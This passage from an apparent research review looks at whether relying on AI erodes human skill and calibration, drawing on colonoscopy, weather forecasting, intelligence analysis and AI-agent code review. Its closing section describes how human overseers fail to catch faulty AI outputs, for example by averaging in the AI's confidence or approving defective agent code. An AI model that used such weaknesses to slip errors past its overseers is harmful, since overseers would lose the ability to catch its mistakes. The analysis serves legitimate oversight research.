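In this example, the loss of skill does more damage than the overconfidence. An expert who gets worse at telling cases apart can stay perfectly calibrated by becoming less confident. Most studies of long-term effects measure only skill, and often only how many abnormalities doctors find. Detection rates don't count false alarms or involve probabilities, so they can't show whether calibration has changed.

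### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers began using an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. From then on, the equipment automatically switched the system on or off depending on the date.

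In the three months before they began using AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterward, on the days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Each endoscopist had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

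The study has no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, the workload rose after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, so they couldn't check whether the endoscopists were hurrying.

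The results with AI make a busier clinic or healthier patients a more plausible explanation, since either would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the AI was on, compared with 28.4% before they had it. If lost skill were the only cause, it would have to be severe enough that doctor and AI together did worse than the doctor alone had done a few months earlier. But the difference between the two rates could be due to chance, so it doesn't rule out lost skill.

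Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low rates to move toward the average when measured again, may also have contributed. The rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the center that started highest, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the one that started lowest. However, regression to the mean should have raised the rates at the two centers that started low, and both fell slightly. It therefore explains why the rate fell more at some centers than at others better than it explains the overall fall.

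Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. On average, each performed only about 40 colonoscopies with AI in the second period, not counting the first 100 procedures that the researchers excluded at each center. That seems too few to erase a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. If that habit carries over to work without AI, detection would fall at once but could recover quickly.

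Whatever the endoscopists missed was probably small. They found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before (0.062) and after (0.063), and they found six cancers before and eight after.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) respond to the study by arguing that doctors may be redirecting their attention instead of simply losing skill. Endoscopists who expect the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the colon or on deciding what to do about a lesion. Detection without AI would then fall while other parts of the work improved. The study didn't measure those other parts. In a reply published alongside the letter, three of the original researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials with proper control groups.

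### Studies that found no decline

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed about 5,000 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted the patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

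| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Afterward, neither group's detection was reliably better or worse than at the start, once differences between patients were taken into account. The experienced group could still have lost up to about five points.

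Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish endoscopists worked without AI between days with it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely. A lapse in attention could disappear once people know the AI isn't coming back. There are other possible explanations. The experienced Norwegians didn't find more polyps with AI, so they may never have relied on it. And if the Polish endoscopists mainly missed very small adenomas, a count of polyps of 5 millimeters or more would not show a similar loss.

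The lack of change among the less experienced endoscopists is also hard to interpret. On average, the third phase was about a year and a half after the first, and people who are still learning would normally improve in that time. A small loss of skill from using AI could have canceled that improvement. Some of these endoscopists also performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. The endoscopists moved between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without it. The Japanese endoscopists' detection without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high detection rates improved. These results fit poorly with the idea that endoscopists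 make less effort between AI sessions.

The Japanese study was also observational, and *Endoscopy*'s editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. Henry and East's (2026) letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that the endoscopists found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it. Henry and East suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers answer that these cancers averaged 2 centimeters across, too large for an AI marker to matter much, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways they hadn't measured. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens their main result, because if patients in the rooms without AI had more disease, the endoscopists' unaided detection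 would look better than it was.

Stronger evidence that disuse can erase a skill comes from accounting. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated, non-AI software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. But a decade without practice is very different from a few months of partial help, and endoscopists who use AI still examine every patient themselves.

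### Weather forecasters and automated guidance

Weather forecasters have worked with computer predictions for far longer than doctors. By the 1970s, American forecasters had physics-based computer models and Model Output Statistics (MOS), which turned the models' output into local forecasts such as a chance of rain. Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services for the western region of the National Weather Service, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that forecasters were starting to pass this guidance on without thinking about it. He called the problem "meteorological cancer". A forecaster could come to work, put the computer's forecast into words and go home without using any meteorological knowledge.

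Snellman partly blamed incentives. When forecasters departed from the guidance, managers criticized them if they were wrong but seldom praised them if they were right. He also doubted that people who normally accepted the guidance could take over in a critical situation, and compared them to athletes who play important games without ever practicing.

His evidence of an actual decline was weak, as he partly admitted. Forecast accuracy in Chicago had fallen for six years and then recovered. In the western region, forecasters' lead over MOS in predicting rain had narrowed, but MOS had been improving, so the lead could have shrunk without forecasters getting any worse.

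From December 1975, the region's headquarters sent each office a weekly comparison of its Brier score with that of MOS, and ranked the offices by how much they had improved on MOS. That winter the forecasters' lead over MOS widened again, and for the two later forecast periods, which ran to about 40 hours ahead, it was larger than ever before. This was a single winter with no comparison region, so unusual weather may have helped. But if the forecasters did recover within months, they had mostly lost motivation, since a lost skill would probably take longer to relearn.

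Later records show that forecasters continued to improve on the guidance. According to Slashdot's *The Danger of Leaving Weather Prediction to AI*, a repost of a news story, a team led by Novak at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) examined two decades of forecasts and found that humans were 20% to 40% more accurate than the two main American models at predicting near-term rain and snow. They often helped most in major storms. They improve ordinary temperature forecasts much less. NOAA's *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* estimates that a forecaster can usefully change at most one daily high and one daily low a week, and that adjusting MOS by a degree or two is a waste of time.

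None of these records measures unaided judgment, because the forecasters had seen the guidance before they improved on it. They could have become worse at forecasting from raw observations and still been good at spotting a model's mistakes. The records therefore rule out the worst outcome that Snellman feared, in which forecasters add nothing, but they don't show whether forecasters could still do as well without guidance. According to *The Future of Humans*, reliance on model guidance became especially evident in the Weather Service from the late 1990s, when forecasters began using it as the starting point for detailed maps. A better test would be to repeat the 1972–73 experiment in Great Falls and Seattle, in which forecasters gave a chance of rain before seeing the computer's forecast.

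### Trainees who learn with AI

Unlike experienced doctors, trainees can't fall back on skills learned before AI arrived. Most trials with trainees, including the randomized trials pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, measure how well they do while the AI is on.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI with three who had learned without it. Each then performed 1,000 colonoscopies independently, without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

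The comparison is between three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it, so the differences are less reliable than the 6,000 patients make them look. Nobody assigned the doctors to their training at random, and detection rates among trainees vary widely, from 14% to 36% in the range the paper cites. One better-than-average doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap. If the effect is real, it may come from a habit of looking longer. The doctors trained with AI spent about nine minutes withdrawing the instrument, which is when endoscopists do most of their searching, and the others spent about eight. However, records of this time were missing for 38% of patients.

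By contrast, a randomized trial in software engineering suggests that using AI can hinder learning. Lenharo reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. They did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check the assistant's work.

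The two results may differ because the AIs left learners different work to do. When an AI marks a polyp, the trainee still has to steer the instrument and examine the spot, and each marker also shows the trainee what a polyp looks like. A coding assistant can produce the answer before the learner has thought about the problem. This is only a guess from two very different studies, but if it is right, systems that write out a full diagnosis carry more risk for medical students than systems that point to part of an image.

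### An AI that taught novices to be less certain

Unlike these studies of learners, the white blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* measured calibration, both before people used an AI and after they stopped. Its 300 novices practiced first with the correct answers and then with the AI's predictions, and then took a final test with neither.

One group saw the AI's original probabilities, a second saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answer, "cancerous" or not. The original probabilities were too cautious for the AI's 94% accuracy because the developers had trained it on people's probability judgments, so it expressed roughly human levels of doubt. After recalibration, more than 80% of the probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%.

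| What people saw | Calibration error, first phase → last phase | Slope $\alpha$, first phase → last phase | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.067 → little change | 0.29 → 0.33 | 2.6 points |
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.29 → 0.55 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 → little change | 0.28 → little change | 3.0 points |

The slope in the table comes from a calibration curve on the log-odds scale. If people state a probability $p$, and the event happens with frequency $q$ when they do, the curve is

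$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

A perfectly calibrated person has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. When $\beta$ isn't zero, the person's probabilities are too high or too low across the whole range. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the person is overconfident, or "over-extreme" in the paper's term.

In the first phase, the group that saw the cautious probabilities had an average slope of 0.29. If we ignore $\beta$, which was small, the cell was cancerous about 65% of the time when they said 90%. By the last phase the slope was 0.55, and the cell was cancerous about 77% of the time when they said 90%. They were still much too sure, but they had corrected a good part of the error, and they gave 90% as an answer less often.

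Participants' calibration could have improved in two ways. They might have become less certain about every cell, turning each 90% into 75% and each 10% into 25%, which wouldn't require learning anything about cells. Or they might have learned which cells are ambiguous and become less certain only about those.

To find out which had happened, the researchers used each person's calibration curve to correct their judgments separately in the first and last phases, then compared the spread of the corrected judgments. The correction undoes any general toning down, so that alone would leave the spread unchanged, whereas learning which cells deserve more certainty would increase it. The spread increased slightly in all three groups, and no more among people who had seen probabilities than among those who had seen only answers. Discrimination and accuracy also improved by similar amounts in every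 group. So the cautious display seems to have taught people a general level of certainty and little about individual cells. The spread comparison was exploratory and had no statistical test, but the discrimination and accuracy results are consistent with it.

The better-calibrated display taught people nothing about calibration because it nearly always showed probabilities close to 0 or 1, which gave them almost no examples of uncertain estimates. The novices' own answers already tended to be that extreme. The display also resembled right-or-wrong feedback, which earlier studies found does not improve calibration. The crowdworkers who predicted incomes also carried an AI's confidence over into judgments they made alone.

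People might not need an AI to learn to be more cautious in general. No group in the experiment was simply told, "When people like you say 90%, they are right about two-thirds of the time." If that sentence worked as well as 100 cautious predictions from an AI, the predictions would be a needlessly slow way to teach the same lesson. Watching an AI might still teach people who ignore such advice, or help people judge how much caution is enough.

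### Designing AI assistance for learning

A display that helps people learn may lead to worse decisions while they use it, because people reject more correct advice from an underconfident AI. For example, a hospital that showed its doctors underconfident probabilities to train them would risk some worse decisions during the training.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the AI's calibrated probability available and labeling any version altered for teaching. A screen could show that the AI gives a cell a 97% chance of being cancerous and, next to it, that a person with the learner's record should say about 75%. The experiment didn't test a labeled display, and people might learn less from a number once they know someone has adjusted it.

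The paper also suggests adapting the display to each person, because an underconfident learner would need bolder examples. To teach people when to be more certain, the AI may have to respond to their particular mistakes. It could show a student several cells they mistook for cancer and point out how those cells differ from cancerous ones. The paper cites work by Noti and colleagues (2025) on people who learn from an AI over repeated interactions, which raises the possibility of designing assistants for long-term learning as well as immediate performance.

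For skills that people already have, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Another idea, drawn from the western region's weekly rankings, is to reward people for improving on the machine. But such rewards could backfire where the machine is already much better than the people using it, since they might depart from good advice just to stand out.

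### Measuring experts' judgment over years

None of the studies here followed experts' probability judgments for years, with and without AI. Research on how AI affects thinking in general is also at an early stage. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 584 empirical papers that reported or investigated harms from digital technology, and only 21 of them concerned AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports, which are a poor way to detect a loss of skill that people may not notice.

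A study that could settle the question would recruit a few hundred professionals who can state probabilities for their cases and later learn the outcomes, such as emergency physicians judging the risk of a bloodstream infection. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to get an AI system immediately and the other half to get the same system three years later. Throughout the study, everyone would judge a random tenth of their cases without AI, and the researchers would track calibration and discrimination separately. With 150 people in each group, and a standard deviation of about 8 points in how much each person's overconfidence changes, the standard error of the difference between groups would be about one point.

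To help explain any decline, the study could pay a bonus for accuracy on some of the cases without AI, which would show whether people had lost ability or were just making less effort. It could also take the AI away from some participants for several months to see whether they recovered. Both groups would need to include trainees, since they might never develop a skill that older colleagues keep.

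Having professionals record their own probability on every case before seeing the AI's would produce far more data and deny no patient the benefit of the AI, but it would also give them practice, which might prevent the decline the study is meant to detect. Limiting unaided judgments to a tenth of cases reduces this problem, although even that may be more practice than most professionals would get in ordinary work.

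## Do the findings hold for intelligence analysts?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from doctors, students and people recruited online. Intelligence analysts also estimate probabilities for a living, but they often can't find out how good their estimates were. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 3,881 judgments from about six years of reports on the Middle East and Africa by a Canadian government unit. About a quarter of the judgments explained something, such as the probable cause of a past event, and later events seldom settle such questions. Another 15% were conditional ("if this happens, that is likely"). Of the 2,315 plain forecasts left, 16% used words like "could" or "might" that were too vague to turn into numbers. About a fifth of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. They therefore scored only 1,514 judgments, or 39% of the total.

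Analysts get so little feedback that they may be especially prone to adopting an AI system's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, feedback reduced how far participants' confidence moved toward the AI's.

An adversary may also deliberately falsify the evidence an analyst sees. An AI system that was well calibrated on past cases will stay that way only if new cases resemble the old ones, and an adversary can make them differ. If a forged document misleads both the analyst and the AI, their judgments will agree, and each may then become more confident because of that agreement.

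Training may help intelligence analysts tell real photographs from AI-generated images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) had 32 US intelligence analysts judge whether pictures were real or AI-generated, before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, mainly because they mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. Everyone took the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The analysts had no AI advice, so the study doesn't show how they would use it.

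Managers and colleagues also review analysts' drafts, so AI advice could change a judgment at several points before a policymaker reads it. Analysts usually express probabilities in words, and the wording could hide the change.

### How well calibrated analysts are without AI

In the unit that Mandel and Barnes studied, 15 analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the division later determined what had happened.

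The forecasts were very good. About 94% were on the right side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074, which in Murphy's breakdown is a calibration error of 0.016, minus a resolution of 0.182, plus a base-rate uncertainty of 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, whereas the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study accounted for about 20%. The comparison probably favors the analysts, because they largely chose what to forecast, while Tetlock's experts answered questions that other people had set.

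Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, which was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers. The effect of difficulty is surprising, because people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their assessments to managers and skeptical readers. The caution may also have come from the managers, who reviewed the forecasts before they entered the record.

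Mandel and Barnes then tested whether a simple formula could correct the underconfidence. It turns a stated probability $f$ into

$$t = \frac{f^{a}}{f^{a} + (1-f)^{a}}$$

This multiplies every forecast by $a$ on the log-odds scale. A value of 2.2 worked best. It turns 60% into 71%, 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%, and lowers probabilities below 50% in the same way. The typical gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2, or to 4.6 when they rounded the corrected forecasts to the nine values the unit already used.

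The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Mandel and Barnes chose $a$ using the same forecasts on which they tested it. Rounding also turns a forecast of 90% into 100%, and few analysts would want to declare a future event certain. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. They add that policymakers who already read the unit's "75%" as a higher probability would need to know about the change, or they would correct the forecasts a second time.

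This warning seems wise, because other national security professionals are badly overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, analyzes more than 60,000 probability assessments by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), when these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. In survey experiments with national security professionals, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found that stating probabilities as numbers made overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate participants.

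The settings may explain much of the contrast. Friedman's officials answered survey questions, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well and needed a manager to approve their forecasts. Kelly and Mandel found with other analysts that the form of the question matters too. The Canadian result therefore describes one unit's reviewed forecasts and may not apply to analysts in general.

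### When extra confidence would help

If AI advice makes people more confident without telling them anything new, it should improve an underconfident analyst's calibration and worsen an overconfident official's. In this table, the shifts after advice are invented, and the frequency for the Canadian analyst comes from the formula above.

| | Says before advice | How often it happens | Says after advice | Calibration gap |
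|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analyst | 75% | 92% | 85% | 17 → 7 points |
| Official in Friedman's survey | 90% | 60% | 95% | 30 → 35 points |

The Canadian analysts had little to gain from better calibration. Their calibration error contributed only 0.016 to their Brier score, so perfect calibration would have lowered it from 0.074 to 0.058. If AI advice also made them slightly worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, they could easily lose more than they gained.

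AI advice would also make an existing correction outdated. If the analyst in the table says 85% after seeing the AI's advice, the formula that turns 75% into 92% will turn 85% into 98%, which is too high. An agency that recalibrates its analysts' forecasts would have to estimate the correction again after introducing an AI system.

### Do national security professionals take advice?

These findings matter only if analysts use the advice. The main evidence on this comes from Logg and colleagues, who ran several experiments to test whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people. In the first, 202 members of the public guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all saw the same estimate, 163 pounds. Those told that it came from other people moved their guesses 30% of the way toward it, and their confidence that they were within ten pounds rose by about 4 points.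 Those told that it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way, and their confidence rose by about 9 points.

People were less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative was their own judgment. In another experiment, 88% of participants chose to base a bonus on a statistical model's estimate instead of another participant's, but only 66% chose the model's estimate over their own.

The last experiment compared 301 people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone guessed the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts, then revised their answers after seeing advice. For the forecasts, the advice was the average from an online forecasting tournament. The researchers told some participants that it came from forecasters and others that it came from an algorithm.

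The lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, which seems to reflect a general reluctance to take advice rather than automation neglect specifically. When the advice supposedly came from people, the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. When it supposedly came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were worse than the lay people's. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm hurt the professionals' accuracy.

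That conclusion rests on only three events. The table gives the Brier score of the advice on each event. The paper's scores run from 0 to 2, so they are halved to match the 0-to-1 scale used here.

| Forecast | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.04 |
| A North American or EU country, or the EU itself, imposes sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 0.77 |
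| The United Kingdom formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.21 |

The advice had an average score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, the advice was 12% and the event happened, so people who started above 12% and followed the advice became less accurate. The advice may still have been sensible when the forecasters gave it, because events with a 12% chance do sometimes happen. Three outcomes are also far too few to show that professionals generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms.

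The finding that the professionals took less advice is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how the events turned out. It still may not apply to intelligence analysts. Logg and colleagues recruited the professionals through national security email lists, and they averaged only 3.7 on a seven-point scale of how often they made forecasts at work, compared with 2.3 for the lay people.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

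Two larger experiments used a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants saw each picture for seven or ten seconds. In most trials, they then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

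Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted about half of their first answers. This means people switched in roughly 45% of disagreements. With AI advice, those who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25% and those who knew most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a progression from aversion through automation bias to a more balanced use of AI.

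The switching rate is a poor measure of automation bias, though, because it counts moves toward right and wrong advice alike. The participants also did little better than chance, getting 53% of the practice rounds right when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by copying an adviser who is right half the time, and could reasonably hope that the adviser knows more.

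There is some reason to doubt that findings from ordinary adults apply to the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn argue that such a sample is suitable because there is no reason to expect these personnel to differ from the public, but their own follow-up found differences. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first experiment who were 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the others got 52%. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public.

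The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The public hardly responded to this information. Military training might explain the differences, but the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the public sample came from nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this count apparently includes people whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to change. If these were all real rejections, people would have rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice, a striking amount of automation neglect, because only about half the trials had correct advice.

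The cadets' results are encouraging for soldiers who have to check an AI's answer against a picture. They provide little evidence about analysts, who may spend days on conflicting reports and have no such picture to check. Neither experiment collected probability judgments, so neither can show whether advice changed anyone's calibration.

### AI at the CIA

The CIA is introducing AI quickly. *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (Defense One, 2026) reports that Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in an April speech that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (Semafor, 2026), all the agency's analytic platforms will include AI coworkers within two years. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta,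 2026) reports that Director John Ratcliffe has said the CIA can't wait for a risk-free approach.

Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, the main conclusions at the start of a report. Drafting these judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because a draft that calls a coup "likely" already contains a probability estimate, and an analyst who edits it may never form an independent one. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw its answer from the start.

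Some intelligence specialists share this concern. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts "may overweight them". She also worries that busy analysts will accept AI text uncritically and that junior analysts will learn less from their mentors. Pfaff works at National Intelligence University, but the note gives her own views, not the government's, and presents no measurements of analysts' behavior.

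Others in the field think the greater danger is moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, also published in the CIA's journal, Schlickenmaier warns that the intelligence community could become obsolete if it doesn't change. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay calling for AI training, notes that even optimistic assessments describe AI's effects on analysts' thinking as uncertain. These arguments are about what might happen, and they don't show whether analysts use AI advice too much, too little or about right.

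### How AI probabilities fit US analytic standards

American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which defines a set of probability terms. "Roughly even chance" means 45–55%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. An analyst who moves from 60% to 75% after seeing an AI's estimate will write "likely" both times, while one who moves from 54% to 56% will change the wording. Researchers who studied only published reports would miss the first shift and exaggerate the second, so they would need the analysts' numerical estimates.

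The directive also distinguishes how likely an event is from how confident analysts are in the basis for their judgment, and tells them not to combine the two in one sentence. An AI's estimate of 70% gives only the likelihood. The estimate could rest on ten reliable reports or one doubtful source, so an analyst who treats a high percentage as a sign of good evidence will confuse likelihood with confidence.

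The directive's requirement that analysts describe their sources could help them avoid counting the same evidence twice, such as an intercepted message that both they and the AI have read. Analysts already watch for circular reporting, in which one source looks like several because it reaches them by different routes. Pfaff recommends recording what the AI contributed and which prompts produced it. A list of the reports the AI used would be at least as useful, although the radiologists who knew that their AI had read the same X-ray still seem to have counted it twice.

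Ellis said the CIA's AI tools will also compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Such a tool could check that a draft uses the approved terms and describes its sources, but it would need more than the draft to check whether "likely" was the right word.

Secret information might make double counting less of a problem, because an outside AI system doesn't have it, and theory suggests that advice is safest when the adviser's evidence differs from one's own. However, an agency's internal system may have access to the same secret reports as its analysts. Secret information may also improve forecasts less than one would expect. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the winning team in a US government forecasting tournament was more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information.

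### The missing experiment

There appears to be no public experiment that scored working analysts' judgments before and after they saw an AI system's probabilities. An agency could run one by asking analysts for a numerical probability on each question in their own field. For each question, it would then randomly assign the analyst to reconsider the judgment without AI, see the AI's probability, or read an AI-drafted paragraph that expresses the same probability in words. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether fluent prose influences analysts more than a number does.

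The agency would record the probability again after the analyst's revision and after the manager's review. If AI advice makes analysts overconfident but managers tone the judgments down, the published reports could stay well calibrated. Managers who consult the same AI might instead take its agreement as confirmation and leave the overconfidence uncorrected.

To study deception, the researchers could add fictional cases with known answers and plant a forged report in some of them for both the analyst and the AI to read. They could then measure how much the AI's agreement raises analysts' confidence in a false conclusion. They would need to score these cases separately, because forgeries would be more common in them than in ordinary work.

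If each condition had 2,000 scored forecasts and the analysts were on the right side of 50% as often as the Canadians, the standard error of a difference in accuracy would be about 0.75 percentage points. The Canadians' underconfidence averaged 7.6 points, so a study this large could detect a fairly small change in it. But a unit like theirs would need more than 20 years to produce 6,000 forecasts that could be scored, so the agency would have to involve many units or ask analysts extra questions that resolve within a few months. It could then publish the scores without revealing the questions. Mandel and Barnes similarly published their results and edited sensitive details out of their examples.

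## Can overseers who see an AI's answer still judge how likely it is to be wrong?

An overseer must approve an AI system's output, reject it or escalate it to someone else. The overseer might be a radiologist signing off an AI-drafted report or a programmer deciding whether to accept an AI agent's code. In either case, the overseer has to estimate the chance that the output is wrong. That estimate is useful only if it carries information that the AI's own confidence doesn't. Otherwise a fixed rule, such as escalating every output the AI is less than 80% sure of, would do the same job with less effort.

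### How averaging can remove a check

Suppose an overseer escalates an output when the chance of error exceeds 20%. This makes sense if letting an error through costs five times as much as an escalation. Judging alone, the overseer puts the chance of error at 30%. The AI states 5%. If the overseer averages the two in log-odds, the result is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{0.30}{0.70}+\log\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)\approx\frac{-0.85-2.94}{2}\approx-1.90$$

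which corresponds to about 13%, so the overseer doesn't escalate.

Whether that is the right result depends on how often outputs with these two estimates are wrong. The table covers 100 such outputs, with a penalty of 1 for each escalation and 5 for each missed error.

| What the overseer's doubt adds | Wrong outputs | Cost of approving all | Cost of escalating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5 | 25 | 100 |
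| Separate evidence, when 10% of all outputs are wrong | 17 | 85 | 100 |
| Separate evidence, when 5% of all outputs are wrong | 30 | 150 | 100 |

In the first two rows the overseer is right to approve. The AI's 5% in the middle row is evidence that the output is correct, because it means this output is only half as likely to be wrong as the AI's average one. In the bottom row, 5% is the AI's usual error rate, which a calibrated overseer has already taken into account. The right estimate is therefore still 30%, and averaging it with the AI's 5% lets 30 errors through.

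An overseer who always averages like this escalates only when their own doubts are very strong. If the AI states a 5% chance of error, the overseer's own estimate has to exceed 54%. If the AI states 1%, it has to exceed 86%. The check is therefore weakest when the AI is most confident, which is a problem if the AI is sometimes confidently wrong.

### Confidence in outputs that overseers wrongly approve

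Programming is a good setting for studying oversight because researchers can establish whether code is correct. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch, such as ignoring refunds in a billing task. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

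The overseers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In the other 43 they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it.

In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than run the required tests, but often the extra check couldn't have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. The time participants spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than how sure they were. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed it and 5.8 when they missed it.

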